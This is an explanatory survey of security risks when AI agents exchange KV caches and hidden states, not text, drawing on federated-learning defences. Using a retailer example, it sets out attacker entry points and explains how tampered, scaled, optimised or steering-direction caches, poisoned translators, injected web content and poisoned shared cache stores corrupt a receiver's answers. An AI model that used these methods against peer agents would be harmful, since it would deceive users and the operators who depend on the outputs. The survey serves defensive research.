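# Defending AI agents that accept internal representations from untrusted peers

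## What agents send each other instead of text, and how federated learning works

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in steps, such as reading files, calling tools and writing answers. Multi-agent systems divide a task among several agents, which normally send each other text. In latent communication, agents instead send sets of numbers from inside the model, called latent messages. The sender computes the message, and the receiver continues its own computation from it. Each transfer is called a handoff, and a peer is any agent from which the receiver accepts messages.

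Latent communication, in which agents send each other internal representations instead of text, is attractive mostly because it is faster. With text, the sender has to write its message piece by piece, and the receiver then has to process every piece again. But with latent communication, the receiver takes in numbers that it did not compute and that nobody can read. If the peer runs on someone else's machine, or an attacker has compromised it, there is no text to inspect. Federated learning, a way of training one model on data spread over many machines, has faced a similar problem for about ten years, because a central server has to merge numerical updates from clients it cannot trust. Researchers have developed many defences for that server, but only some carry over to latent communication. Working out which ones do requires a fairly concrete picture of both settings.

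### From a sentence to a cache

Suppose agent A, a cheap helper, opens an e-mail that reads "The meeting moved to Tuesday," and agent B, the main agent, has to tell the user when the meeting is. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sentence has about six, counting the full stop. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which replaces every vector with a new one of the same length. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In the early layers, the hidden state for "Tuesday" encodes little more than the word. In later layers, it can also encode that Tuesday is the new date of a meeting.

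Attention is the mechanism that brings in the surrounding words. At each layer the model computes three shorter vectors from each token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it multiplies that token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values vᵢ in those proportions:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d), output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

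Here d is the length of a key. When B's model processes the question "When is the meeting?", the value for "Tuesday" can dominate the output if its key matches the query well. Every layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when later tokens arrive, so the model stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache. During prefill, the model reads its whole input and builds the cache. It then begins decoding, writing one token at a time and adding each new token's keys and values to the cache. Prefill is slow when the input is long. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, timed it at almost seven seconds for a 32,768-token input to Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on a server with eight GPUs.

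During decoding, the model gets the e-mail's content only from the cache, not from the original text. Whoever supplies the cache therefore effectively decides what the model takes the e-mail to say. The baseline for what follows is native inference, in which B reads the original text and builds its own cache.

### Embeddings, hidden states and caches

A sending agent can share representations from different layers of its model. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods published up to July 2026 and sorts them mainly by what they transmit. The simplest option is to send embeddings. CIPHER sends an average of the embeddings of all the words the sender might have written next, weighted by their probabilities. If agent A's model gives "Tuesday" a 70 per cent chance and "Thursday" 30 per cent, agent B receives a vector that mixes the two in that ratio. This preserves A's uncertainty,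 whereas a text message would have named only one day.

In Interlat, which Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, the sender transmits its last-layer hidden states, one per token of the message it would have written. A small trained adapter rescales them, and the receiver places them among its own input embeddings, between two marker tokens. They then pass through every layer of the receiver, as word embeddings would. *Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead converts the sender's states into inputs for the slots that a vision-language model reserves for image features.

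A KV cache goes in deeper, since it supplies keys and values at every layer directly and the receiver's lower layers get no chance to rework them. LatentMAS, by Zou, Yang and colleagues in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), does this without any training. Each agent "thinks" by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input, with no word chosen in between, and then hands its entire cache to the next agent. That cache covers both the input and the wordless reasoning. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) starts from the same arrangement, with four agents that run one model in sequence. Writing Mᵢ for the memory that agent i passes on, and ⊕ for joining caches end to end,

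Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ ⊕ (cache from agent i's prefill) ⊕ (cache from agent i's reasoning)

Only the last agent produces text. This formula never removes an entry, so a bad entry from the first agent is still there when the fourth agent answers.

In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), both models read the same text. A trained network, the fuser, takes the two caches at each layer and computes a correction, which the receiver adds to its own cache. A gate for each layer switches the correction on or off. This matters to a defender because the receiver has its own version of the context, computed before anything arrives from the other model, to compare against. In LatentMAS and the prefill-skipping systems below, the receiver has no such version.

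All of these channels can hold far more data than text. Liu estimates that a single token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 131,072 bits. The hidden state conveys less information than its size suggests, because much of that space carries nothing the receiver uses, but the space still gives an attacker plenty of room.

### How big a cache is

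The size of a cache follows from the model's dimensions:

bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores a key and a value. Ministral 3 3B, a small open model that Heo and colleagues used, has 26 layers, 8 KV heads (heads with their own stored keys and values) and a head dimension of 128. At the usual 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 26 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 106,496 bytes. The six tokens of the e-mail take about 640 kilobytes, compared with 29 bytes for the sentence as text. A 32,768-token context takes about 3.5 gigabytes.

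Caches in working systems are of similar size. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) had several specialist agents send full caches to a coordinator and recorded about 279 megabytes per question with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Caches this large have tended to stay inside one building. Newer models produce smaller ones because they use full attention in only a few layers and give the rest a memory of bounded size. According to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, one server running the conventional model MiniMax-M2.5 produces about 60 gigabits of cache per second on 32,000-token inputs. The hybrid MiMo-V2-Flash produces under 5, which an ordinary link between data centres can carry. Moving caches more easily helps operators, but it also means that more parties will handle them.

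### Why another model's cache needs a translator

LatentMAS agents can exchange raw caches because they share a model. A raw cache from one model does not work in a different one. The models may differ in their number of layers or heads, or in how they split text into tokens. Matching dimensions do not help much, since each model learns its own way of encoding information, so the seventeenth number in a key may matter a great deal in one model and mean something unrelated in another. Fu and colleagues plotted the raw caches of two Qwen3 models and found them far apart. After a small network learned to convert the larger model's cache, the converted cache fell inside the region that the smaller model uses.

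A fitted or trained map of this kind is a translator; papers also call it a mapper or a link. The simplest one is the linear regression of Heo and colleagues, who work at the chip maker NVIDIA. They gave both models the same 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens each and recorded both caches. Keeping every fourth token left about 128,000 examples. For one head in one layer of the receiver, the sender's stored keys form a table X with a row per token, and the receiver's own keys for the same tokens form a table Y. After centring both tables, they solve for the matrix W that brings XW closest to Y, with a small penalty λ on large entries:

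W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, with λ = 0.01

This is ridge regression, which needs no training loop. A second matrix does the same for the values, and the procedure repeats for every head in every layer. Fitting one pair of models took 47 to 87 minutes.

Two refinements make the translation work. First, each receiver layer draws on several sender layers, because one model may spread over many layers what the other stores in one. When Qwen3 14B sent to Qwen3 32B, one sender layer explained 56 per cent of the variance in the receiver's keys and 32 per cent in its values, while eight layers explained 79 and 65 per cent. Second, because these models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, the translator undoes the sender's rotation, maps the key and then applies the receiver's rotation.

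Heo and colleagues then had the receiver answer test questions using only the translated cache. The table shows its accuracy as a share of its accuracy under native inference.

| Sender → receiver | Average over five tests | Maths word problems only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 8B | 76.2% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 72.8% | 18.2% |
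| Ministral 3 3B → 14B | 44.2% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 41.6% | 1.6% |

The averages overstate how well the weak pairs perform, because four of the five tests are multiple choice and guessing gets some answers right. Measured from chance level, the last two pairs keep only 15 and 11 per cent. The experiment had no attacker. Even honest translated messages are inexact, by amounts that vary widely from one pair to the next.

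A close fit also doesn't reliably predict a good outcome. Across twelve transfers, the fit of the keys on the calibration texts had a correlation of −0.20 with the accuracy the receiver kept on one of the tests. The outcome depended on where the errors fell. A small error can ruin the answer if it lies in a direction the receiver's queries depend on, while an error the queries never pick up does no harm. This suggests that measuring how far a message lies from the expected one may not be a reliable way to detect tampering.

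Other translators use a neural network instead of regression. On the two failing Ministral pairs, a small network restored accuracy on a commonsense test to above 90 per cent of the native level. Fu and colleagues train their fuser on the receiver's next-word predictions, so it learns to produce useful answers without having to reproduce the cache. Translating directly between every pair of models requires a separate translator for each direction, so five models need twenty. Vision Wormhole avoids this by mapping every model to and from one shared reference space, again with ridge regression on texts that all the models have processed.

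Passing caches between model families is harder because their tokens don't line up. In August, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing*, passed caches from Llama 3.1 70B to Qwen2.5 7B, which then scored 44.0 per cent on a test, compared with 45.7 per cent natively. In October, Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Telepathy*, presented a method that covers twelve models from six families and lets the receiver skip prefill. The paper describes the method as the first of its kind for multi-agent systems, which seems a little generous given the August result, but its coverage is much wider.

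### What is in use at the end of 2026

Production systems routinely move KV caches, nearly always between copies of one model run by one operator. Large services run prefill and decoding on separate machines and transfer the cache between them, an arrangement that *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes as standard. Providers also keep the caches of prompts that recur, though customers still send and receive text. Cloudflare's *prompt caching* documentation explains that a request benefits only if it reaches the model instance that holds the cache.

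Latent messages between agents are still mostly confined to research. Du and colleagues call Interlat a feasibility study. Most methods need access to the internals of both models, so in practice they require open-weight models or a single company that runs all the models. Lu, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Unified AI Gateway*, find that exact cache reuse within one model is widely supported, but that no existing gateway coordinates choosing a model with translating caches between models.

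The distinction between the two is becoming less clear, however. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that translated prefill is beginning to appear as a hosted service, citing a company post of 4 November. It also cites a Gartner forecast that more than 60 per cent of multi-agent systems will combine agents from different vendors by 2028. As far as published work shows, organisations do not yet exchange caches with each other, so there is time to settle the defences first.

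### One round of federated learning

Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016 to train models on data that stays on people's phones. Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current model, a long list of numbers w, to a group of clients. Each client trains its copy for a while on its own data and sends back only the change, its update Δₖ. The server averages the updates, usually weighting each by the client's share of the data, nₖ/n, and applies the result:

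w_new = w + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ

The server has to combine updates that can point in opposite directions even when every participant is honest and has calculated correctly. In a simplified example, the model is a single number, the predicted length of a hospital stay, and it starts at 5 days. Two hospitals take part with equal amounts of data. Stays average 2 days at the children's hospital and 10 at the geriatric hospital. If each moves the prediction halfway towards its own average, the children's hospital sends −1.5 and the geriatric hospital sends +2.5. The server averages these to +0.5 and moves the model to 5.5. Further rounds bring it towards 6, the correct average for the two hospitals combined.

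If a third, malicious client sends +284, the average update becomes +95 and the model lands on exactly 100. Plain averaging lets any single participant do this. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that prevents a bounded number of bad vectors from moving the result far. The median, here 2.5, would have withstood this attack. But the malicious client could instead send −2, which is close to the children's hospital's update. A server that discards the outlier would then discard the geriatric hospital's honest update.

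Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, after a 1982 paper about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. A Byzantine peer may send anything, including messages designed to do the most harm. The term applies regardless of motive or competence, so it covers a broken machine as well as a clever attacker.

Honest agents can disagree even more sharply than honest federated clients. Brito and Baquero point out that an honest specialist can be an outlier precisely because it saw information the others did not. Designers of federated learning systems tolerate differences between clients, but designers of multi-agent systems often create them on purpose by giving each agent a different document to read. Agents' messages are also harder to compare. Every federated client changes the same list of parameters, so the server can compare updates number by number,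 whereas the caches of two different models have no common coordinates until a translator supplies them. A federated server can also test the merged model before anyone uses it, or restore an earlier copy, while a latent message takes effect in the next answer or tool call.

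## Deciding which peers and components to distrust

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they would have to control and what they want. Writing one before choosing defences is worthwhile because a check that stops one attacker may not stop another. For instance, a digital signature can show that nobody altered a cache on its way to the receiver, but it doesn't help if the sender was dishonest.

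### An example: four specialists and a coordinator

A toy retailer is deciding whether to sign a contract with a new supplier. Four specialist agents each read part of the evidence and send a KV cache to a coordinator, which writes the recommendation:

- The contract agent reads the draft contract.
- The sales agent reads the retailer's own sales figures.
- The web agent reads news and product reviews.
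- The credit agent, which an outside credit-rating company runs, reads that company's records of the supplier's debts.

The first three agents run the same open-weight model as the coordinator. The credit agent runs a different model, so its cache must pass through a translator. Each specialist also sends a one-line summary in text. A cache store keeps the caches of frequently used documents, such as the retailer's standard terms, so that other employees' requests can reuse them. The coordinator can also send e-mails and place orders.

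This closely follows the system that Brito and Baquero tested, which had 253 specialists across 65 questions, or about four per question. They gave each hidden fact to exactly one specialist. In the retailer's case, only the credit agent knows that the supplier has missed several loan payments.

An attacker might want the coordinator to give a wrong answer, such as recommending a supplier that is about to go bankrupt, or an unsafe answer that its safety training should have prevented, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a web page. The attacker might also want to obtain private data, such as the sales figures, or to cause an outage, in which the coordinator produces nothing useful. These goals roughly follow the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. The OECD summarises the taxonomy's categories as attacks on a system's integrity, privacy or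 availability, with misuse as a further category for generative AI.

### Five entry points

An attacker could get into the retailer's system in five places. A cache travels as a tensor, which is an array of numbers.

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | Goals it serves |
|---|---|---|
| The content a peer reads | A web page, e-mail or document that a specialist will open | Wrong and unsafe answers; leaks, if the coordinator can send data out |
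| The peer's model | The specialist's machine, or the model file it runs | All four |
| The tensor in transit | A server, network link or software tool between specialist and coordinator | Leaks, with read access; wrong answers, unsafe answers and outages, with write access |
| The translator | Its training data or its finished weights | Wrong answers, unsafe answers and outages; leaks, if an outside service runs it |
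| The cache store | Often only an ordinary user account | Wrong and unsafe answers for later users; leaks through timing |

Hostile content is the easiest attack to mount, since anyone can publish a product review. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the usual defence is to train the model to ignore them. But Baser and colleagues point out that such training assumes the model reads the material itself. The retailer's coordinator works from a cache that the web agent computed and never reads the material, so hardening the coordinator alone may achieve little.

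An honest credit company could still run a bad peer model. An intruder could control its servers, or the company could have downloaded a tampered model from a public site such as Hugging Face. The translator would not reveal this, because it accepts a cache from any model with the expected architecture. The credit agent also sees everything the coordinator sends it, including at least the supplier's name.

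The caches of the three in-house agents also need protection from attacks on the tensor in transit, even though only the credit agent's cache crosses the internet. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to reach a cache inside an organisation: compromised servers, software that moves caches around, third-party handoff components, and debugging tools that record a model's internal states. In the paper's threat model, the attacker cannot touch the prompts, the text messages, the model weights or the final agent, so a retailer that monitored only those would see nothing unusual.

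An attacker who obtains the translator's weights can use them to craft more effective hostile text, even if they can't change the translator. Baser and colleagues also note that commercial services already fit translators on data supplied by customers and let the customers download the results, so several parties may handle both the data and the weights.

The cache store is probably the easiest entry point to overlook, because the attacker may never touch a cache directly. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, can move caches out of GPU memory into ordinary memory, storage or other machines, where several servers can share them. The risk arises because a passage's cache depends on the text that came before the passage when the model computed the cache. Traditional stores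 reuse a cache only when the new request begins with exactly the same text, so the earlier text always matches. Some newer stores reuse a passage's cache wherever the passage appears, even if the text before it is different.

*HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary user can attack those newer stores by submitting a popular document with their own text placed before it. The store may later give other users the resulting cache of the document, which carries the influence of the attacker's text even though the victim's own request contains nothing suspicious. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) shows a similar weakness in systems that save the caches of a model's past reasoning. Such a system may discard a misleading passage and run a safety check on the text that follows it, but the cache of that text still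 carries the influence of the discarded passage.

Stores can also leak information, because a request runs faster when its text is already in the cache. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), another customer on the same hardware can use this timing to work out whether someone has submitted a particular prompt. The paper also describes how a hardware error can corrupt a shared block of cache without any attacker, by flipping one bit. The damage persists and affects only the requests that share the block.

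Baser and colleagues also count repeated handoffs as an entry point, because errors can accumulate each time a translator converts a cache. The retailer can leave this out of its threat model because each cache is handed off only once.

### How much access the attacker has

Brito and Baquero sort attackers into three levels of access:

- **Text only.** The attacker controls what a specialist writes in its summary but cannot change the numbers in its cache.
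- **Write access to the tensor.** The attacker can also alter the cache or replace it, for example with one from a different question, while the summary still looks plausible.
- **Write access plus gradients.** The attacker can also calculate how a small change to each number in the cache would affect the coordinator's answer. This makes it possible to search for a harmful change that stays within the normal range.

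The author of a hostile web page has text-only access, and less of it than a dishonest specialist would have. The credit company has write access, because it produces the cache. It could also compute gradients by running its own copy of the coordinator's open-weight model. But exact gradients depend on everything the coordinator reads, including the caches of the other three specialists. An attacker who can't see those caches would have to guess them, so having the model's weights isn't quite the same as having full gradient access.

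Other 2026 studies don't all fit this ladder. The strongest attacker that Baser and colleagues consider knows the weights of the sender, the translator and the receiver, but can only add text to a prompt. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who prepares ordinary text on a local copy of the model, or on a substitute, and then submits it. The attacker in Wang and colleagues' study can change caches and has recordings of earlier runs. It therefore seems best to list what an attacker can change separately from what they know. If the retailer treated everyone who can only send text as a weak attacker, it would underestimate someone who has studied its models.

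A reasonable threat model for the retailer might read:

- The coordinator's model and the machine it runs on are trustworthy.
- Any web page may be hostile, and its author may know which models the retailer uses.
- The credit company may be dishonest or compromised. It can send any cache at all, and it has a copy of the coordinator's model.
- The three in-house specialists run the intended models, but they may read hostile content, and someone may alter their caches after they send them.
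- Any employee may submit text whose cache ends up in the store.
- At most one specialist is malicious at a time.

The last assumption, which Brito and Baquero also made in their main experiments, is the most fragile. If two of the four specialists were malicious, the honest ones would no longer be a majority, and rejecting both bad caches would discard about half of the evidence.

### How a latent message compares with a federated update

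The table sets out the differences that matter to a defender, using the retailer's system as the example of latent communication.

| | Federated update | Latent message | Helps or hurts the defender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the effect lasts | Stays in the shared model until later training removes it or the server restores an old copy | Usually one answer or one session | Helps: deleting the cache usually ends the problem |
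| Number of participants | Often hundreds or thousands | Four | Hurts statistical checks, since one bad peer is a quarter of the total; helps with vetting, since the retailer can investigate each peer |
| How alike honest messages are | Computed from different data, but for the same training task | Computed from different documents on purpose | Hurts: the unusual message may contain the crucial fact |
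| How the receiver combines them | Averages them, with weights set in advance | Attends to them, with weights that depend on the messages | Hurts: one entry can take nearly all the weight |
| Whether coordinates mean the same thing | Yes, every client changes the same parameters | Only between agents with the same model, and even then the tenth entry is a different word in each cache | Hurts: the receiver can't compare caches number by number |
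| Whether a validation set exists | The server can test the merged model on data it has kept aside | Nobody yet knows the right answer to a new question | Hurts: the receiver can't measure the damage before answering |
| Time available for checking | Minutes or hours per round | Less than a second | Hurts: a slow check cancels the benefit of sending a cache |

Caches are not always short-lived. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes attacks that last for one model call, for one session or across sessions from those embedded in a model's weights or training data. A bad cache that the coordinator uses once and deletes is short-lived, but one that enters the cache store can last across sessions. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that outlast a session. The survey covers work up to April 2026, before Zhang and Zhu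 and their colleagues published their attacks on stores. Even a short-lived cache can do permanent harm if the coordinator places an order because of it.

Of all the rows, the one on averaging and attention probably matters most, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose the coordinator attends to 4,001 cache entries, one of them malicious. All the keys have length 12, as does the query, and each key has 128 numbers. If the honest keys are at right angles to the query, each has a score of 0. A malicious key that points in the same direction as the query has a score of 12 × 12/√128, or about 12.7. Its share of the attention is

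e^12.7 / (e^12.7 + 4,000) ≈ 0.99

In an equal average of 4,001 updates, a single participant's share would be 0.025 per cent, whatever it sent. One cache entry would rarely dominate attention as completely as in this example, because real honest keys don't all score zero and a model has many heads. But the malicious key here is no larger than the honest ones. Limiting the size of each contribution works fairly well when a server averages updates, but it doesn't limit a cache entry's influence in the same way.

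Discarding unusual messages also does more harm here than in federated learning. A federated server with a thousand clients loses little when it drops one honest update, but the retailer would lose its only evidence of the missed loan payments. Brito and Baquero examined 21 questions that their system answered correctly without an attacker. For 10 of them, removing one particular specialist made the answer wrong.

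Some federated defences need trusted data. FLTrust, for example, compares each client's update with one that the server computes from a small set of clean examples. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a demonstration in which participants train a shared model on their drawings, predicts from simulations that plain averaging should dilute a single poisoner and FLTrust should suppress partial attacks, but that neither should work if every participant poisons the same class. The retailer has no equivalent set of clean answers about a supplier it has never used. It could check the contract agent by having the coordinator read the contract, but the coordinator would then have to do the prefill that the cache was supposed to save. It can't check the credit agent this way, although that is the peer it has most reason to distrust, because the agent's records stay with the outside company.

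The time limit is just as tight. Brito and Baquero estimated that their system took 2.38 seconds per question with caches and 3.01 seconds with text, assuming that the specialists work in parallel. A check that adds more than 0.63 seconds would make the cache version slower than text. The retailer might accept the slower speed, because caches also gave more accurate answers in these tests.

### Attacks on answers and attacks on training

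The comparison above concerns inference, when the coordinator is answering a question. An attack on the training of the translator is much closer to federated poisoning. With ridge regression, the resemblance is visible in the formula. As Baser and colleagues point out, the fit depends on its data only through two sums, XᵀX and XᵀY. If several parties contribute training texts, and Xₖ and Yₖ hold the rows from party k after centring, then

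XᵀX = Σₖ XₖᵀXₖ and XᵀY = Σₖ XₖᵀYₖ

Each party adds its own term to a shared total, much as each federated client adds its update to the average.

Neural-network translators have similar weaknesses. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer, 2026) studied two kinds of attacker. One could change the translator's weights directly, like a federated client that sends any update it likes. The other could only add examples to the training data, like a client whose local data is corrupt. The test of this weaker attacker added 212 harmful examples to 1,904 harmless ones and left the training procedure unchanged. In both cases the altered translator stayed in use for later questions, so the attacker needed to succeed only once.

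The retailer has more ways to defend the training of its translator than to defend a single answer. It can spend hours on the checks and test the finished translator on questions whose answers it knows. All the training rows also describe the same pair of models, so their coordinates match. The retailer may be better placed than a federated server, which never sees its clients' data, because it can read the training texts. It loses that advantage if the credit company supplies only the two sums or a finished translator. With a finished translator, it also can't separate one contributor's influence from another's.

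## What altered latent messages do to the receiver

In the retailer's system, the credit company can send any cache it likes, and an intruder could change the in-house caches on their way to the coordinator. How much harm either could do depends on how a language model reacts to altered caches. Two studies from May and June 2026 tested this by editing caches directly. Two later studies used only ordinary text to get altered caches into a shared store.

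### One bad cache among several

Brito and Baquero ran their main attacks on 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark of group decisions in which each member knows things the others don't. All the agents ran Qwen3-4B. Each specialist read its evidence, took five steps of wordless reasoning, and sent the coordinator the cache of both, along with its visible summary. Without an attacker, the coordinator's answer matched the reference answer exactly on 21 questions, or 32.3 per cent. This score is low, but the same model scored only 27.7 per cent when it read all the evidence in one prompt.

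They then compromised one specialist per question. Most of the attacks changed only the cache entries from its wordless reasoning, not the entries for the text it had read. The exception was a lying specialist, which had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer and produced its cache normally.

| What happened to one specialist | Exact matches out of 65 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 32.3% |
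| Random numbers replaced its reasoning entries | 0 | 0% |
| Its reasoning entries grew eightfold | 0 | 0% |
| Its reasoning entries changed sign | 23 | 35.4% |
| Random numbers of normal overall size replaced them | 23 | 35.4% |
| Entries from a neighbouring question replaced them, at normal size | 22 | 33.8% |
| Entries optimised to do harm replaced them, at normal size | 5 | 7.7% |
| It argued for a wrong answer | 15 | 23.1% |

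The two crudest attacks left no correct answers, even though the other specialists' caches were intact. The bad specialist's summary still looked plausible, so someone who checked only the summaries would have missed the problem.

The result for the lying specialist is much weaker. The coordinator lost nine correct answers and gained three, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven (p = 0.146). The text version of the system scored higher with a liar than without one (32.3 against 23.1 per cent), which suggests that results from 65 questions are noisy. There is better evidence that the lie steered the coordinator, which gave the liar's preferred answer on 27 of the 65 questions. Brito and Baquero reran the coordinator with every combination of specialists on a subset of 16 questions, and on 10 of those questions the liar's cache made that answer more likely on average.

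The crude attacks also worked on HotPotQA, a much larger test whose questions require facts from more than one document. On 7,405 of these questions, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 44.8 per cent to zero under both replacement with random numbers and eightfold scaling. Random replacement did less damage to Qwen3-8B, whose score fell from 52.3 to about 36 per cent on HotPotQA and from 41.5 to 20.0 per cent on HiddenBench. Eightfold scaling damaged the larger model as much as the smaller one.

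### Why size matters so much

It may seem odd that multiplying entries by eight is fatal while reversing them does nothing. The attention formula suggests a reason: multiplying an entry's key by eight multiplies its score by eight, and its weight grows exponentially with the score. Suppose one reasoning entry has a score of 1.5 and 1,000 other entries have scores of 0. The entry's share of the attention is

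- unaltered: e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.4 per cent
- eight times larger: e^12 / (e^12 + 1,000) ≈ 99 per cent
- with its sign reversed: e^−1.5 / (e^−1.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.02 per cent

The enlarged entry crowds out all the coordinator's other information, and the value it returns is also eight times too large. Reversing the sign keeps the score within the ordinary range, so the coordinator loses at most one small contribution. This would also explain why random numbers were harmless once Brito and Baquero scaled them to the size of honest entries.

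A receiver can catch oversized entries by measuring them, but the optimised entries in the table were no larger than unaltered ones and still eliminated about three quarters of the correct answers. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the same method cut the score from 47.0 to 16.0 per cent.

However, the attacker has to compute gradients through the coordinator for each question. They also have to know the correct answer, because the method works by making that answer less likely. When Brito and Baquero reused changes computed for a neighbouring question, the score was 24.6 per cent, and its difference from the unattacked score could be due to chance. A single change applied to every question did no harm. Nobody has tested how well the attack works when the attacker has to guess the other specialists' caches, as the credit company would.

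### Reusing the effects of earlier attacks

Wang and colleagues found a change that an attacker can prepare in advance. They used LatentMAS with four Qwen3-4B agents. A planner, a critic and a refiner pass caches in sequence to a judger, which writes the answer. The researchers ran each question once normally and once with malicious text in an agent's instructions, and kept the questions that only the normal run got right. They condensed the differences between the two runs' internal states into a single direction, then added a multiple of it to runs that contained no malicious text.

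The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, where the clean system scored 87.0 per cent. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences vary most. The other column uses directions the researchers trained to make the wrong answers more likely.

| What the researchers changed | PCA direction | Trained direction |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's hidden states | 69.3% | 29.2% |
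| Critic's hidden states | 86.7% | 25.7% |
| Refiner's hidden states | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| Cache from planner to critic | 43.4% | 13.3% |
| Cache from critic to refiner | 48.7% | 2.7% |
| Cache from refiner to judger | 49.6% | 19.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the handoffs are more vulnerable than the agents' own hidden states. That clearly holds for the PCA directions, but less well for the trained directions, which did serious damage everywhere. On a programming test, accuracy was 3.1 per cent after a trained change to the refiner's hidden states and 46.3 per cent after a change to the cache it sent. A receiver can't treat the two as separate problems, because a change to a peer's hidden states also affects the cache the peer computes afterwards.

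These figures are close to worst cases because the researchers tried many layers and strengths and reported the most damaging setting that still produced well-formed answers. Across all valid settings for PCA changes to whole caches, median accuracy was 81.0 per cent.

The direction of the change mattered more than its size. Changes in random directions, with the same size, place and strength, left accuracy at 87.9, 90.4 and 72.3 per cent for the three handoffs. Directions taken from the differences between ordinary runs also did far less damage than those from attacked runs. This fits Brito and Baquero's finding that models mostly tolerate random noise of ordinary size, but not a change chosen for its effect. However, in one setting, three random directions gave an average accuracy of 60.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 46.4 points, which suggests that one of the three ruined nearly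 every answer.

The prepared directions also worked on new questions. On 113 maths problems that the researchers had set aside, changes to the handoffs kept 92.0 per cent of their effect. Some directions also worked on other tasks. One from the maths problems cut accuracy on the programming test from 60.4 to 12.8 per cent, although directions from the programming test had little effect on maths accuracy.

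The wrong answers could look reasonable. One problem was to find how many grams of chips someone can eat with 200 calories left, when a 60-gram serving has 250 calories. The clean system answered 48 grams. After a change to the planner's hidden states, the system counted only whole servings and answered zero.

All of this requires recordings of earlier runs and write access to a live run. An intruder on the retailer's servers might have both, but someone who writes a hostile web page would not.

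### What changing keys and values does

Wang and colleagues also changed the keys and the values separately. With PCA directions, accuracy averaged over the three handoffs was 65.5 per cent when they changed only the keys, 87.9 per cent when they changed only the values, and 47.2 per cent when they changed both.

The attention formula helps to explain the difference, since keys set the weights and values supply the content. If an attacker adds a vector δ to the key of entry i, its weight relative to the other entries is multiplied by

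exp(q·δ/√d)

If the attacker instead adds a vector ε to its value, the output changes by

aᵢε

where aᵢ is the share of attention that the entry already had. The effect of a changed key can therefore grow exponentially, while the effect of a changed value can't exceed the change itself and is tiny for an entry that the model was ignoring.

For example, suppose the coordinator is working out whether the supplier pays its debts. Two entries from the credit agent's cache matter: "missed", with a score of 3 and 88 per cent of the attention, and "paid", with a score of 1 and 12 per cent. If an attacker changes the keys so that the scores swap, the shares swap too, and the coordinator takes in mostly "paid", although both values are unchanged. An attacker who can change only values would do best to alter the one for "missed", since the coordinator already gives it most of its attention. An attacker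 who can change both can do more damage, because altered keys can draw attention to an entry whose value is false.

The evidence that values matter less than keys is weaker than the averages suggest, because the paper's figures conflict. When values in the cache passed from critic to refiner are altered at the same layer and strength, one table gives an accuracy of 88.5 per cent and another gives a drop of 57.8 points. The figures for the cache passed from refiner to judger conflict in the same way. Protecting only the keys would therefore be unwise.

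### Larger models and real tasks

Both studies offer some hope that larger models are more robust. When Wang and colleagues' system used Qwen3-8B instead of Qwen3-4B, PCA changes to the three handoffs reduced its accuracy from 88.3 per cent to between 61.1 and 81.4 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 80.5 per cent to between 54.9 and 75.2 per cent. But a comparison of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters is weak evidence about the much larger models that companies use for important work, and a determined attacker could also search harder for a damaging change.

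The tests also used short questions with known answers. None of them checked whether an altered cache can make an agent send an e-mail or place an order, which the retailer has most reason to worry about. In both studies all the agents shared one model, but the credit agent's cache has to pass through a translator, which might weaken a malicious change, pass it on intact or make it worse.

### Poisoning a shared cache with ordinary text

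An attacker can sometimes alter a cache without editing its values directly. Zhang and colleagues did this by submitting a popular document, with their own text in front of it, to a store that reuses a passage's cache wherever the passage appears.

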